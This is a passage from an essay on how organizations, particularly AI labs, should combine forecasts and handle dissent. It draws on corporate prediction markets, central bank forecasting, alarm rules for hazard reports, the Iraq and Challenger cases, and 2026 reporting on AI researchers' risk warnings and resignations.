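| Who could trade | All employees | Staff with relevant expertise | 58 hand-picked employees |
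| People who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Main subjects | Company goals, products, outside news | Weekly car sales, new features | The economy, commodity prices, politics |
| Reward | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | Lottery for several $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |
| Mean squared error compared with experts | About a quarter lower | About a quarter lower | 8–9% lower |

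These errors are for quantities, such as car sales or an economic statistic, rather than yes-or-no events. Ford provides the most demanding comparison because its experts made formal forecasts that the company used to plan purchasing and production. At Google and Koch, the "expert forecasts" came from people who had only chosen the ranges or thresholds for the contracts and may have put less effort into forecasting. But Ford also had the least data, with 78 weekly forecasts for six types of vehicle. If its market and experts had been equally accurate, a difference as large as the one observed could have arisen by chance about one time in ten.

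Ford could still have made a better forecast by combining the market's forecast with its experts'. In the combination that best fitted actual sales, the market's forecast had a weight of 0.67 and the experts' had 0.38, so the experts seem to have known things that the market price didn't reflect.

The markets also influenced at least one decision. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for an important project, as traders had correctly predicted. An executive joked at a company meeting about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing", then announced changes to the plan. Google made the hire the next quarter. Cowgill and Zitzewitz considered testing whether having a market on a goal made it more likely to be met, but there were too few goals to detect a realistic effect.

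### Optimism about the company's own projects

Traders in Google's internal prediction markets were too optimistic, even though they could win prizes for accuracy. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that contracts on outcomes good for the company were overpriced by about ten percentage points. In markets with two possible outcomes, the better one for Google traded at an average of 46% but happened only about 20% of the time, counting each trade once.

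The bias was strongest where employees had the most control. Contracts on Google finishing projects on schedule were overpriced by about 24 points. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found no statistically significant optimism about product quality or demand for Google's products, and traders were too pessimistic about outside news. Koch's traders bet on events they didn't control and showed almost no bias, although Koch had also chosen them for their expertise.

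People working on a project and their friends made about 10% of the trades, and they tended to bet on success. They may have done this to impress managers or because they believed in the project. Contracts on good outcomes also traded three to four points higher after a 2% rise in Google's share price, though this effect soon faded. Employees trying to mislead managers would have little reason to do so mainly after the shares rose, so some of the optimism was probably sincere. New employees were especially optimistic, perhaps because they had not yet learned that a deadline might be a goal rather than a forecast.

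Other traders corrected much of the bias. Longer-serving engineers at headquarters were less optimistic than average and made more profit. Traders who did badly were also less likely to keep trading, and the optimism had essentially disappeared by the end of the study in September 2007.

An AI company can't count on this happening in a prediction market about a secret model. If only the team building the model may trade, nobody outside the team can bet against its optimism. The company should be especially wary of a team's forecast that the team's own safeguards will be ready on time.

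### People who sit together bet together

A market with over a thousand traders can have far fewer independent opinions. Cowgill and colleagues compared Google employees' trades with the exact locations of their desks. A colleague's earlier bet on an outcome made an employee sitting ten feet away 12–20% more likely to take the same side in a trade. Google (2008) wrote on its blog that the trades of nearby colleagues were the best predictor its researchers had found.

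Among employees on the same floor, trades were less correlated the farther apart people sat, though a five-foot wall between two desks made little difference. Employees on different floors of one building traded no more alike than employees in different cities.

Google employees changed desks about every 90 days, which let the researchers test whether sitting together made people trade alike or Google had seated like-minded people together. People traded like their current neighbours and those from three months earlier, but not like those they would sit beside three months later. Sitting together therefore seems to have made their opinions more alike. Professional relationships also had an effect, but friendships did not strongly predict similar trading.

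Many of the questions had little to do with the traders' jobs, so people may have discussed them only when it was easy. A lab's safety and security teams might exchange evidence about a dangerous model wherever they sat. Still, two teams that share a floor could be less independent than they look on the organization chart, and the company could check later whether their errors are unusually similar.

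### Why company markets lapse

Many large companies have tried prediction markets, but few have kept them. Hewlett-Packard seems to have stopped when its collaboration with Caltech ended. Google's first market ended after its main advocates left, though the company later started another. Yagudin and colleagues are much more confident that companies fail to adopt markets than about why. They recommend against internal markets except in limited contexts, and generally prefer other ways of combining forecasts.

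Part of the problem is the work of maintaining a market's software, attracting traders and writing new questions. A useful question has to be about something employees know and managers don't, and its outcome must be clear enough to settle the bets. Even if a market made decisions 20% better, managers might not notice and might drop the market after a trial.

Accurate forecasts can also be unwelcome. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or limited a market after it predicted problems with a project. One of those projects became a high-profile debacle. The managers may have disliked early evidence of failure, or they may have already known about the problems and wanted to keep them from the wider staff. Strumpf expects middle managers to lobby against markets that could weaken their control over information.

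Markets can create bad incentives of their own. Strumpf warns that an employee could bet against a project and then sabotage it for profit, and that causing a failure is much easier than causing a success. Small prizes reduce the temptation but also give people less reason to research difficult questions. An AI company would have to be especially careful about letting staff profit from a security failure they could cause.

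A small market may not be the best forecasting method. *Prediction markets* (Healy and colleagues, 2010) found that a Delphi-style poll did better than a market in laboratory experiments with few traders and complex information. A lab that can tell only a dozen people about a dangerous capability faces similar conditions.

The companies' markets also mainly covered results at most months away. Google designed its questions to resolve by the end of the quarter. Such markets might suit a lab's forecasts of test scores or security deadlines, but their track record provides little evidence about how well a market would predict a rare catastrophe.

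### Bets on confidential information

An open market gives every trader a summary of what the company knows. Google restricted information about some projects too tightly to let all employees bet on them. It also avoided markets on the subjects most relevant to its share price, such as advertising revenue, partly because an accurate market could turn employees into insiders under securities law. Its markets covered just over 60% of its quarterly goals.

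Another problem for AI companies is that their employees can now bet on AI releases outside the company. The Information reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that several Polymarket accounts had bet on OpenAI releasing a new language model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000. That doesn't prove the account owners had inside information, but companies were already extending their confidentiality rules to cover prediction markets. The Information also reported that bets on the latest OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million in a week.

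The sums can be much larger for one person. In 2026, US authorities charged a Google security engineer with making more than $1 million on Polymarket by using inside information about what people were searching for (ABC News, *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M*, 2026).

An internal market would make such bets easier. If the internal price implied a 95% chance of a release this week while a public contract paying $1 sold for 40 cents, employees could expect to make 55 cents on each contract. Their bets could raise the public price and alert competitors. A lab could instead collect sensitive forecasts privately and show the combined result only to people who need it. This would protect the information better but lose the wide participation that helped correct optimism at Google.

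### The case for one official number

A company's teams have to act together, however it produces its forecasts. If they plan for different dates, each team's plan can be sensible on its own but useless without the others. For example, a safeguard might need new computing infrastructure, trained staff and monitoring software. If the infrastructure team plans to be ready in six months, the hiring team in 12 and the software team in 18, the safeguard won't be ready for 18 months.

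| | Each team uses its own date | All teams plan for month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard is ready | Month 18 | Month 12 |
| Time without it if the company needs it in month 12 | 6 months | None |
| Time without it if the company needs it in month 9 | 9 months | 3 months |
| Time the infrastructure waits for the rest | 12 months | None |

A shared date can help even if it turns out to be wrong. If the company needs the safeguard in month nine, planning for month 12 leaves it unprotected for three months, a third as long as planning for month 18 would. The choice of date still matters, because if everyone planned for month 18, the company would avoid paying for idle infrastructure but would be no safer.

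Without an official date, teams may also spend time guessing what other teams will do. If the software team expects the infrastructure to be late, it has a reason to start later, which gives the hiring team a reason to wait too. An official date can prevent this if staff believe other teams will follow it.

Publishing one number also makes the company accountable. In the running example, the teams' forecasts range from 5% to 70%. If the company publishes nothing, it can later point to whichever team was closest and claim it saw the result coming. If it publishes a single forecast in advance, outsiders can score it, and employees and regulators know what they are disagreeing with. Critics could examine Anthropic's official timeline in this way because the company had committed to a date.

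These are strong reasons to have an official number, but they don't require every team to believe it. A team that expects a capability in 2029 can still prepare for 2027. And if being late is worse than being early, the best date to plan for will often be earlier than the company's central estimate. If each month of being early costs *E* and each month of being late costs *L*, the cheapest date to be ready is the one where

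chance that the company needs the safeguard sooner = *E*/(*E* + *L*).

If being a month late costs four times as much as being a month early, this chance is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The company should expect such a date to be too early four times out of five. If it published the date as its forecast, its forecasters would look inaccurate even though the plan was sensible. The company therefore needs to say whether an official date is its best estimate, its planning date or a target.

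### How one electronics company reached a consensus

*Managing Functional Biases in Organizational Forecasts* (Rogelio Oliva and Noel Watson, 2009) describes how a consumer electronics company replaced conflicting departmental forecasts with one forecast for its supply chain. Shops could run out of products if the forecast was too low, and the company could be left with stock it couldn't sell if it was too high. Forecast accuracy rose from 58% in the summer of 2002 to 88% in the autumn of 2003.

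Oliva and Watson distinguish intentional bias, which comes from incentives and internal power, from unintentional bias, which comes from gaps in people's information or procedures. The company's process addressed both:

- Departments worked from a shared set of assumptions about such things as prices and promotions, so they could see whether they disagreed about the facts or about what would follow from them.
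- Different groups made their own forecasts before meeting to agree on one, which made it harder for the most powerful department to start the discussion with its preferred number.
- An independent group managed the process. It had less reason than the sales or product staff to favour a high or low forecast.

The independent group's role was to run the process without imposing its own answer, which seems to have made the forecast more acceptable to the departments that had to act on it. A lab could likewise have a small group collect its teams' forecasts and assumptions, as long as the group's budget didn't depend on the answer.

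The case study covers one company with no comparison group, so it can't show how much each feature contributed. Sales forecasters also get quick feedback, unlike people who forecast rare AI incidents. Oliva and Watson found that a new coordination system creates new biases. For instance, a team that learns the group trusts detailed spreadsheets might add detail without having better evidence.

### Staff forecasts and policymakers' forecasts

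Central banks have long combined expert forecasts with official judgments. At the US Federal Reserve, staff economists prepare forecasts for the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates. *The FOMC versus the Staff* (2008), by Christina and David Romer, covers years when the policymakers also made forecasts twice a year and could see the staff forecasts before making their own.

The Romers found that the best way to combine the two sets of forecasts for inflation and unemployment was to give essentially all the weight to the staff's, even though the policymakers had the staff's work as well as their own experience. The evidence on economic growth was less clear, but it also suggested that the policymakers added little. Differences between the two sets of forecasts helped to predict unusual interest-rate decisions, so the policymakers seem to have acted on judgments that did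 not improve their forecasts.

In *A Defense of the FOMC* (2012), Martin Ellison and Thomas Sargent replied that the comparison was unfair. They argued that the policymakers were describing a bad case, rather than the most likely outcome, so that they could choose a policy that would work tolerably well even if their model of the economy was wrong. Ellison and Sargent showed that this interpretation could explain the Romers' findings.

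The same confusion could arise in a lab. Suppose the evaluation team gives a model a 10% chance of crossing a threshold, and an executive writes 30% because they want safeguards that can cope if the team has missed something. If 10% is the correct probability, the executive's number has an expected squared error 0.04 higher than the team's. The extra error is a fair criticism of the 30% as a forecast, but it doesn't show that the executive chose the wrong safeguards.

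Ellison and Sargent's defence is harder to test if nobody labels a forecast as a bad case beforehand, because an official could use the defence to excuse any forecast that turned out too gloomy. A lab can avoid this by asking its officials for two numbers, one for what they expect and one for what they want the company to be ready for. If the lab also records the staff's combined forecast before an official changes it, it can eventually repeat the Romers' test on its own officials.

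### Nineteen projections or one

Central banks also differ in how much disagreement they publish. Four times a year, the Federal Reserve publishes individual projections for growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates from up to 19 policymakers, without naming them. It also publishes the median and the full range. Each policymaker assumes that the Fed will follow the policy they personally consider appropriate, so two people with different inflation projections may agree about the economy but disagree about interest rates. An AI company would have the same difficulty comparing its teams' risk forecasts if one assumed strong safeguards and another assumed none.

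The Bank of England has traditionally published a collective forecast from its nine-member Monetary Policy Committee. The members vote separately on interest rates, and the Bank publishes their votes, so sharing a forecast has never required them to agree on a decision. But when a member votes against the majority, the collective forecast can make it hard to tell whether that member disagreed with the forecast or wanted a different policy response to it.

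Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in April 2024, after it and many other forecasters had badly underestimated inflation. He recommended that the Bank replace outdated software, improve its economic models, give less prominence to its central forecast, and publish alternative scenarios. He also recommended dropping its "fan charts", which showed uncertainty as widening bands around the forecast. He did not recommend that the Bank copy the Fed's use of individual policymakers' projections, and he deferred the question of whether the Bank's policymakers should forecast the interest rates they set.

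The Bank has since made more use of scenarios, including ones in which inflation is more persistent than expected. In November 2025 it also began to publish each committee member's explanation of their vote in the minutes, under the member's name. It kept publishing a collective projection, so readers could compare each member's reasoning with the official forecast.

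## Dissent and alarm rules: when a minority view should change a decision

The Bank of England records its minority's reasons, but the majority still sets the interest rate. Majority rule is reasonable when setting the rate too high does about as much harm as setting it too low. But when a company is deciding whether to release a possibly dangerous model, missing a real hazard may do far more harm than a few weeks' delay, so it may be right to let one worried team stop the release even if that team is probably mistaken.

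### How many reports it should take

An alarm rule sets how many teams must report a hazard before the company acts. Suppose five teams separately examine each new model, and their errors are independent. Each team has a 50% chance of noticing a serious hazard if there is one, and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm if there isn't.

| The company acts if a hazard is reported by | Real hazards caught | False alarms when there is no hazard |
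|---|---|---|
| At least one team | 97% | 41% |
| At least two teams | 81% | 8% |
| At least three teams | 50% | Under 1% |
| At least four teams | 19% | Under 0.1% |

If each of five teams independently misses half of all hazards, a company that acts on any single team's report misses a hazard only when all five teams do, which happens about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). A majority rule would miss half of all hazards. A company that acts when the median of the five forecasts passes a threshold is using a majority rule, perhaps without realizing it, because the median can't pass the threshold until three teams' forecasts do.

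These figures don't show which rule is best, because that depends on how common hazards are and what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose one model in ten has the hazard, and a delay always prevents the harm. Delay is then worthwhile if

chance that the hazard is real × cost of a miss > cost of a delay.

| Teams reporting a hazard | Chance that it is real | Delay if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
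| None | 0.6% | 171 times as much as a delay |
| One | 5% | 20 times as much |
| Two | 32% | 3.1 times as much |
| Three | 81% | 1.2 times as much |

After a single report, the company estimates a 5% chance that the model is hazardous. If the hazard would cost $1 billion, the expected loss is $50 million, so the company should accept a $20 million delay even though the model is probably fine. If the delay would cost $200 million, it should wait for a second report before delaying. The estimate is 5% in both cases, so nobody needs to exaggerate the danger to justify the cheaper delay.

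All this depends on the teams' independence. If all five teams think alike, they all report a hazard or none does, so every rule catches 50% of hazards and raises false alarms 10% of the time. Five reports are then no more informative than one, and the chance that the hazard is real is 36%, compared with 99.7% if the teams were independent.

Partial dependence can be just as damaging. Suppose four teams rely on the same test report and the fifth has its own evidence. Acting on a warning from any team would catch 75% of hazards, with 19% false alarms. Requiring warnings from two teams would catch only 50%, because the fifth team's warning would never be enough without the other four. A company that asks for a second opinion before acting may therefore ignore the only team with different evidence.

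The company can also respond in stages. A single report could trigger an independent check, and the company would delay only if the check confirmed the hazard. If the check gives the right answer 90% of the time, this catches 87% of hazards and reduces false alarms to 4%. Both figures are better than those from requiring two reports. But the company would have to run the check on nearly half of its models, and the check must not be prone to the same errors as the teams.

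### Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, most US intelligence agencies judged in a classified estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, writing that the evidence did not "add up to a compelling case" that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme. The Energy Department agreed that Iraq was rebuilding the programme but doubted that some aluminium tubes, cited as important evidence, were for enriching uranium. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

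The classified estimate recorded these dissents in some detail, but a public version released days later made the agencies look more united. It said all intelligence experts agreed that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons. It also said some specialists doubted the purpose of the tubes, but it didn't name their agencies, so readers couldn't tell that the doubters included the department with the government's centrifuge experts. The US Senate's intelligence committee criticised these omissions in 2004. Members of Congress could read the full estimate, but the Washington Post reported that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond its five-page summary.

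Recording dissent cannot correct a bias that everyone shares. No agency, not even the State Department's bureau, dissented from the judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which was also wrong.

The case also shows a danger in alarm rules. A rule of acting on any one agency's warning would have ignored the dissenters, because they thought the threat was smaller than the majority did. Ignoring such dissent may be acceptable when acting means postponing a product, but here acting meant going to war. The more harm a false alarm would do, the more weight the company or government should give to people who say there is no hazard.

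### Challenger and NASA's dissent procedure

The evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, argued for postponing it. They feared cold weather would stop the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints from sealing properly. Thiokol at first recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the O-rings on the coldest previous flight. NASA officials challenged the evidence. Thiokol's managers then met privately. One told the head of engineering to put on his management hat, and the managers reversed the recommendation. The shuttle launched at about 36°F (2°C) and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

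The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that the people who made the final launch decision didn't know that Thiokol had first recommended against launching, or that its engineers still opposed it. They received one company view in favour of launching, which hid the disagreement.

The engineers also had a stronger case than they presented. Their charts concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The commission added the flights without damage. O-rings had been damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven with damage was about one in 300. A procedure that recorded the objection would have helped, and so would having an analyst spend an evening on the data from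 all the flights.

After losing a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, NASA adopted a formal procedure for dissent. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it or ask for a higher-level review. If there is time, both sides write a joint document setting out the facts they agree on, their different positions and their recommendations. It goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is also told. Managers must record their decision and give it to the dissenter, who can appeal as far as the head of NASA.

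This procedure lets a single engineer make senior managers look at a problem, but not cancel the launch. As in the earlier example, one report triggers a check. The joint document should also make it harder for a manager to shorten the objection until it sounds trivial. An AI company could use the same procedure when a team disputes a finding that a model is below a threshold.

### How often dissenters are wrong

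Iraq and Challenger are well-known examples of dissent because the dissenters were right. Objections that turn out to be mistaken get little attention. In the five-team example, a hazard reported by only one team is real 5% of the time, so a company that reviewed all its lone dissents would find that 95% were mistaken. If it remembered only the other 5%, it would greatly overestimate how reliable dissenters are.

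Some recorded dissents have been badly wrong. Around 1960, US Air Force intelligence repeatedly dissented from other agencies' estimates of the Soviet Union's long-range missiles, arguing for higher numbers. Satellite photographs showed that even the lower estimates had been too high. The Air Force had a reason to exaggerate, since a larger Soviet arsenal would have justified more American missiles and bombers.

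Other dissents are hard to score. In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam might break off the fuel tank and damage the shuttle. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, approved the launch. The two officials recorded their objections but did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely. If the officials had thought there was a 2% chance of disaster, the safe return would be very weak evidence that they were wrong.

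Hindsight can also make the evidence behind a dissent look stronger than it was. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers broadly followed their normal rules. In her account, they had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as routine, and the engineers' case against launching seemed weak by the standards everyone was using. To judge how well it handles dissent, an AI company should therefore review all its recorded dissents, including those about models that caused no trouble. It should also have dissenters state probabilities, because a statement like "I have serious concerns" can't be shown to be wrong.

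No reliable general figure seems to exist for how often recorded dissents prove right. A company would have to build up its own, which would take years for rare hazards. In the meantime, it should not ignore dissents just because most are mistaken. If missing a real hazard does 50 times as much harm as a delay, the company should act even on reports that are wrong 97% of the time.

### What a consensus on climate left out

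A group can leave a severe outcome out of its consensus because members can't agree how likely it is, even if none of them thinks it impossible. In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues made this criticism of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarizes climate research for governments. They argued that consensus had been valuable for showing that people were warming the planet, but that now the main conclusions were well established, policymakers also needed to understand the more extreme possibilities that a consensus tends to exclude or play down.

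Their main example was sea level. The IPCC's 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range left out any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because the available models could not represent it well. The report disclosed the omission, but a reader who remembered only the numbers would have thought 59 centimetres was close to the worst case. The IPCC's next report, in 2013, included an estimate for faster ice flow and gave a likely range of up to 98 centimetres by 2100 under its highest emissions scenario.

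Leaving a poorly understood process out of a forecast amounts to assuming it will contribute nothing, which may be the least defensible estimate. An AI company could make the same mistake if it based its official risk rating only on hazards it has good tests for. Suppose its teams agree on a 1% risk from hazards they can test, but disagree about whether another hazard adds 0.1% or 5%. The company could publish the 1% with a footnote, but it should base its safeguards at least partly on the 5% estimate.

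Oppenheimer and colleagues wanted such assessments to give more attention to disagreements between models, evidence from the distant past, and the judgments of individual experts. These would be less authoritative than a consensus statement, but a government deciding how high to build a sea wall may need them more.

### Appointed critics and sincere ones

If no one objects to a group's plan, a company can appoint a devil's advocate to criticise it, whatever their own opinion. In a related method, dialectical inquiry, one side develops a plan and the other develops a rival plan from opposite assumptions.

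*Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (David Schweiger and colleagues, 1986) compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with seeking consensus. Groups analysed a business case, and judges rated their work. Both methods led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily, and were keener to keep working together. A company that asked its staff which method they preferred might therefore choose consensus, even though it led to the worst recommendations in the study.

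In a 1990 meta-analysis of experiments, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy was more effective than giving people an expert's recommendation without criticism. He did not find that either devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry was generally better than the other.

An appointed critic seems less useful than someone who really disagrees. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with various kinds of devil's advocate, even when the devil's advocate was known to hold the view they had been told to argue. In a related experiment the same year, Nemeth and others found that a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more arguments for their original position. People may find it easier to dismiss an objection when they know the critic was assigned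 to object.

These were short laboratory exercises that mostly measured the quality of ideas and arguments, so they don't show that a sincere dissenter makes forecasts more accurate. But they suggest that a company should look for a real dissenter before assigning someone the role. If the security team already thinks a model is dangerous, it should present its own case. A permanent team of critics, such as Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team, can be either real or assigned dissenters, depending on whether its members believe their criticisms and whether colleagues think they do.

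### Evan Hubinger's two answers

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems behave in line with human goals (alignment science), wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he also considered the risk from current models low. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic had rated the risk from automated research low but mentioned "early signs of potential acceleration".

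Hubinger's estimate of a 10% risk of extinction doesn't contradict the "low" rating, because the rating is about Anthropic's present models and his estimate covers AI from any developer over ten years. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* explains that his main concern was superintelligence that could emerge when AI systems help to build ever more capable successors.

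Both answers could be right. If the risk of extinction were 0.01% this year and doubled every year, it would add up to about 10% over ten years. A company that rated only the current year's risk could correctly call it low several times in a row while the total risk over the decade remained very high. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. A report limited to present models could omit that and still contain no false statements.

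Other insiders may disagree about the near future as well. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His view is harder to reconcile with a low rating, though "meaningful" could mean 1% or 20%.

Hubinger's estimate is not unusual among AI researchers. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) compares it with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when asked about losing control of AI. The superforecasters in the tournament described earlier gave a far lower figure, so whether Hubinger counts as a dissenter depends on the comparison group.

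### The resignations of Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He added that executives and senior researchers expressed fear in private but softened their language in public. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, said in a personal capacity that employees' concern increased with their seniority. If these accounts are right, leaders could not have relied on their experts' public statements to learn what those experts thought.

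But Coxon was not objecting mainly to Anthropic's forecast. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake, but thought it was inadequate to the competitive pressure and that private companies should not make such decisions alone. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* adds that Coxon did not consider current AI a threat to civilization. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon reported having seen no case of Anthropic compromising safety to outlast competitors, but feared that it would have to cut corners if the race continued.

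Coxon and Hubinger therefore had fairly similar expectations about AI, but one left the industry and the other stayed. Merging their forecasts would not have settled their disagreement, because it was about what a company should do given a risk both considered serious.

Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. It pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, and said it supported a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to pace the release of powerful models. This is a stronger answer to the charge of hiding the danger than to the charge of racing toward it.

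Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that critics suspect such warnings are hype meant to raise the companies' valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from competitors. Coxon gave up Anthropic shares that would have vested two months later, which is evidence of sincerity, but still owned shares in OpenAI. Even if sincere, Coxon could still be wrong, and had worked at Anthropic for only four months.

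Counting every public warning as a separate alarm would also be a mistake. Hubinger and Marks posted in response to Coxon, and more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed a joint letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Many of these people probably read the same research and talk to one another. The attention a warning gets also doesn't measure the strength of its evidence. Coxon's post got more than 100 million views, while a nearly identical one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, got 6.1 million (Fortune, 2026). Coxon's later post may have reached more people because the public had become more worried, even if its argument was no better.

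David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI was more about how the company works. Robinson had been responsible for the safety reports for 12 of its launches and left after three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an October essay, Robinson wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) reports that Robinson also told NPR that the "culture is broken". OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

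Robinson had an unusually good view of how OpenAI prepares its launches, but one former employee's account can't show how typical the problems were. If the account is accurate, a written alarm rule would not be enough. Suppose a team reports a hazard three weeks before a launch, and checking it takes five weeks. The company has to delay the launch or ignore the report, and people who expect to be ignored may not report anything.

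### Channels for reporting concerns

Employees need a way to raise an alarm without resigning. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a 2024 open letter in which 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind said confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns. They asked companies to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

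Employees now have more ways to raise concerns. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later in 2024, and that year's version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff anonymously report possible breaches of the policy. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and inform directors of reports at least every quarter. It also protects certain employees from retaliation if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law.

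That protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover someone like Coxon, who worked on training models. Whistleblower channels also mainly suit reports of misconduct or specific dangers. An employee who thinks the company's 2% estimate should be 20% may have no broken rule to report. NASA's procedure suits that kind of disagreement better, because the dissenter only has to show a serious technical dispute.

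### What preserved dissent costs

A low threshold for action produces many false alarms. If one model in ten is hazardous and the company acts on any single report, about four out of five alarms will be false. After a few of these, teams may hesitate to report anything. If each team's chance of reporting a real hazard fell from 50% to 20%, even acting on a single report would catch only 67% of hazards. A company should therefore avoid embarrassing people whose honest alarms turn out to be false.

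Keeping several views on file can also make it unclear who is responsible for a decision. An executive who releases a dangerous model can say that the experts were divided, and each team can assume that another would have spoken up. An official number helps, as does naming the person who can override an alarm and requiring them to write down why. Their reasons should address the specific dissent, because a statement like "We considered all views" would fit any decision.

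Written dissents can leak too. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, citing the Wall Street Journal). OpenAI said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). A company has good reasons to protect details of a dangerous capability, whatever the motives of the person sharing them. But the dismissals could make other researchers more cautious about discussing risks, even with people who are allowed to know. Keeping the technical details separate from the forecast and its main reasons would let more staff see the disagreement without showing them how to exploit the model.

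Leaders may also use a range of forecasts to justify what they already wanted to do. Before the Iraq war, a Pentagon policy office told senior officials that the links between Iraq and al-Qaeda were stronger than the intelligence agencies believed the evidence supported. The Pentagon's inspector general concluded in 2007 that this was inappropriate, though not illegal. The office held a minority view, as the State Department's bureau did on nuclear weapons, but on al-Qaeda the consensus was closer to the truth.

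An AI executive whose teams' forecasts range from 5% to 70% could cite the policy team's 5% to justify a launch, or the security team's higher forecast to justify a larger security budget. The company can make this harder by choosing its alarm rule before the forecasts come in. An executive who wants to launch despite an alarm then has to override the rule openly and can't just quote the 5% forecast.
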